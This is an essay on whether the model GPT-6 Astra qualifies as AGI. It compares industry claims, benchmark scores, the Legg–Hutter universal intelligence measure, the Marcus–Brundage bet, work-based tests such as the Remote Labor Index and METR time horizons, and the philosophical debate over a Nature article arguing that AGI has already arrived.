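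Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether this was an official announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. AGI would once have triggered certain terms in the contract, but a fixed period has replaced that trigger, so OpenAI no longer needs a legally precise definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

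Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, in a post that credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Astra can't have convinced Huang, because he had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026).

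Some observers agreed that AGI had arrived but used a modest definition of it. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes four stages of AGI. A system at the lowest stage works on related tasks for days, but only within one domain and under close supervision, so it can count as AGI without being very general. *Levels of AGI* had already classed ChatGPT as an "emerging" AGI in 2023.

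### What testers had measured

On 10 September the AGI Society checked Astra against the tests for general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. It found direct results for some tests, evidence only from earlier GPT models for others, and no direct evaluation of several proposed dimensions.

Most of the direct results came from OpenAI. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. ARC Prize independently tested it on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

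The evidence for the Turing test came from earlier GPT models, as did the evidence for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Probably the best-known Turing test result is from March 2025, when judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. It would be surprising if Astra couldn't do this, but a newer model isn't automatically better at impersonating a human. Developers may have trained Astra to be clear and honest about being an AI, which would make it worse at impersonation without making it less intelligent.

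The third group is harder to list exactly, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* indicates what was missing at launch. Its tables cover computer use, professional work, programming, academic questions, science and health, cybersecurity, alignment, long contexts and abstract reasoning. None of the tests involves a robot, so the tables have no result for the coffee test, and none is devoted to social understanding.

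Memory is less well covered than it appears. Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right item among similar ones in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, but that test measures how well it uses its context window, not lasting memory. Astra can also keep notes and search earlier context windows in OpenAI's programming tool, so anyone calculating its AGI Score would have to decide whether those notes count as lasting memory.

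The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. If we combined the best results of several systems, the combination could look general even if no single system was.

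OpenAI's tables also include the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and Claude Fable 5 (62.1). Anyone who called Astra AGI based on that index would have to say the same of the three Claude models. The case for singling out Astra depends on specific strengths, such as learning new games and operating computers.

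### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't list any abilities or refer to people. They defined an agent's intelligence as its success across all the environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

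Suppose there are only two environments, a simple game with a 3-bit program and a complicated one with a 5-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A gets a reward of 1 in the simple game and 0.2 in the complicated one, so its score is about 0.131. Agent B gets 0.5 and 1, for a score of about 0.094. A scores higher because it does better in the simple game, which has four times the weight.

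Nobody can calculate the real score. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to check what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can tell us which. There are also infinitely many environments to test.

The result also depends on the programming language. If the simple game took 5 bits in another language and the complicated one took 3, A would score 0.056 and B 0.141, reversing their order. Although the definition doesn't require a list of human abilities, someone still has to choose a language, and that choice can change which agent ranks as more intelligent.

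José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, a practical test related to this measure. It generates interactive environments automatically and can test agents of different ability and speed. ARC-AGI-3 also puts systems in unfamiliar environments, but people designed its games and kept the ones that other people could finish. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the range of environments is much narrower.

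### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* records a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

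They described four of the tasks as ones we might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of human ability. In the order they list them, the tasks seem to divide like this:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours.
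- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
- **The most proficient people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A system that completed every task in the first two groups would score six and fail, so passing requires at least two tasks from the last group. Very few humans could pass, so failing is weak evidence that a system lacks ordinary human breadth, even though passing would be impressive.

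The rules were drafted more carefully than the task list. The tasks can't be split among ten separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because hardware progress is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

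Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. When Astra came out, he wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, as quoted in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*.

That now looks doubtful for the mathematics task, because Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. Under a later clarification, a system would have to convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas and get all 20 right, using only results that existing formal libraries contain or that take little extra reading. One proof doesn't meet that standard, but it is good evidence that the task is feasible, which is what the judges have to decide. The ARC-AGI-3 results are similarly relevant to the video-game task, although those games are visually much simpler than most commercial ones.

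### Tests of real work

Information Age reports that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Several proposals directly test how well systems perform work instead of testing the abilities it requires.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test". An AI or a skilled professional would get a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software, and a judge would set several days of work. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI would pass if it did the job as well as a skilled person.

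Developers can't tune a model to the task because the judge keeps it secret beforehand. Several days of training and feedback would also test learning and memory, which most benchmarks neglect. But one job is a small sample, and Ng doesn't specify how many a system must pass. A system that passed ten out of ten randomly chosen jobs could still fail about a quarter of all such jobs (0.74^10 is about 5%).

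The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

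A second professional of equal skill would presumably match or beat the original work only a little more than half the time, so these percentages should be compared with that rate rather than with 100%. By that standard, Fable 5.2 is fairly close to a typical freelancer on these projects. Astra is well short, which counts against calling it an AGI under OpenAI's own charter.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model could do equally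 long work of other kinds, such as teaching a class.

A model can work alone for much less time when it has to be more reliable. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 manages 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. If the risk of failure were constant over time, the 80% figure would be nearly four hours. The shorter time suggests that the model fails early on some kinds of task and handles others well. An employer who needs a dependable worker and a researcher who can retry failed runs could reasonably judge the same model differently.

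Huxiu also describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave without proper thought. This is only an anecdote, but running the shop required sound judgement over months, with no finished product to hand in. Neither the freelance index nor METR's tasks test much of that kind of judgement.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objects to any economic definition of AGI. She told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that such definitions neglect care and ethical judgement. If hospitals cut nurses' pay, nursing would become less economically valuable, but a machine that could do it would be no less intelligent.

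### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | What it samples | Lists dimensions? | Human comparison | Pass mark | Newest system scored | Largest omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (2007) | All computable environments | No | None | None | None; nobody can calculate it | A usable test |
| 2012 roadmap | Scenarios such as preschool | 14 areas | Varies; a practised ten-year-old for coffee | 90% of areas is "close" | No overall result | Tasks for many of its areas |
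| *Levels of AGI* | Cognitive tasks, unspecified | No | Skilled adults | 50th percentile for "competent" | Systems from 2023 | The tasks |
| AGI Score | Tests of narrow abilities | Ten | Well-educated adult | 100% | GPT-5 | Negotiation and most movement |
| DeepMind's framework | Targeted tasks for each faculty | Ten | Representative adults | None; median and 99th percentile for reference | No full profile | Good tests for several faculties |
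| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar grid games | Four components, scored together | Members of the public | None for AGI | Models from December 2026 | Language and social life |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Ten mostly creative or technical tasks | No | Ordinary adults to prizewinners | Eight of ten | No ruling from the judges | Physical action |
| Turing-AGI Test | Remote work chosen by a judge | No | Skilled professional | Equal performance | None reported | A rule for how many jobs |
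| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | No | The professional's own work | None | Claude Fable 5.2 | Continuing jobs |
| METR's time horizons | Mostly software tasks | No | Skilled people's working time | None | Models from November 2026 | Most other work |

The proposals with the most detailed lists of abilities have the oldest results or no complete results, while the ones with recent scores test narrow kinds of task. This is probably because the detailed proposals take more work to apply. A tester can run a new model through a set of games or software jobs automatically, but an AGI Score requires a person to grade dozens of abilities, and a DeepMind profile requires a large human sample for each faculty. As a result, public debate about a new model relies mainly on the tests that cover the narrowest range of abilities.

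### The argument that AGI had already arrived

Seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that existing language models were already generally intelligent. They start from a common definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence within each.

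Chen and colleagues then remove requirements that no individual person meets. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the argument, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They think leading models meet the first two tiers, which is more than we require of most people to call them intelligent.

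They answer specific objections in the same way. People have false memories too, so inventing facts doesn't disqualify a machine. Neither does learning slowly, since a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed a single year. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence, so a machine doesn't need a body to be intelligent.

The argument works well against critics who demand perfection, but the reply about learning is weaker. The two chess masters are equally good at chess, but the one who needed only a year would probably learn the next game faster. By Chollet's definition, that difference in learning speed is a difference in intelligence.

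Philosophers raised other problems in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by comparison with humans but later call the demand for a body human-centred. If the standard is what people can do, it isn't obvious why movement should be left out. Will Conner objected that a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises the article for moving from general intelligence to "AGI" as if they were the same thing.

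Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the article relies on benchmark results and weakens the original meaning of AGI. They cite earlier work, by Legg and Hutter among others, that required robust performance in many environments, including new ones. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure, so it is still a matter of judgement whether a model meets this older standard.

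Their best evidence is about how models reach answers. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often gave the same final ratings but used different criteria. When evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models stayed confident. A test that scored only the final ratings would have missed these differences. The experiment dates from 2025, however, so it doesn't show that Astra has the same weakness.

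### Facts about Astra and choices of yardstick

A complete record of what Astra would do on every possible task would settle some of these arguments but not others.

It would show how much Astra's performance drops when a familiar problem changes slightly, which matters for Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint that models are brittle. It would also settle a challenge from Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, who told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Someone could test that prediction now with a few dozen children.

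But finding Walsh's trivial failures wouldn't settle the argument about AGI. Chen and colleagues don't require mastery of every task, so they could accept the failures and keep their conclusion. Walsh seems to expect an AGI to match all human cognitive abilities, so he would count even small gaps against a system. To resolve this, they would have to agree on how many gaps an AGI may have and how serious those can be.

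Memory raises both kinds of question. A test could establish whether Astra can learn something on Monday and use it in a new session on Friday, with and without saved notes. Huxiu reports that the notations Astra invents for the ARC games are lost after each task, so it can't build on them. If a test confirmed that Astra retains nothing, Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a zero on one of their ten dimensions. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. He compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories.

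Some critics think no record of behaviour could be enough to show that a system is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin points out on Daily Nous that a gigantic table of stored replies could in principle answer any typed question without being intelligent. He thinks we can justifiably infer intelligence from a person's answers because we know they come from something like our own minds, but that we can't make the same inference for a computer. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) likewise objects that the *Nature* argument depends on functionalism, a theory that identifies a mind by what it does.

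Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that next-token prediction, the known mechanism of language models, already explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. This is less convincing, because knowing that a model learned by predicting text doesn't explain how it works out the rules of a new game. We also wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

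Musser reports that two early advocates of AGI also have doubts about current models. Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd objection to human-level AI, since the standard is matching a capable person. Checking the second would require a test of creativity, which most of the proposals lack. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power. Astra needed fewer moves than people on ARC-AGI-3, but its best run cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize. Bach and ARC Prize can accept both results and still disagree about which kind of efficiency matters.

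Huxiu argues that the dispute would have disappeared if Astra had really crossed the threshold. That would follow only if everyone were using the same threshold. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions, so people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.
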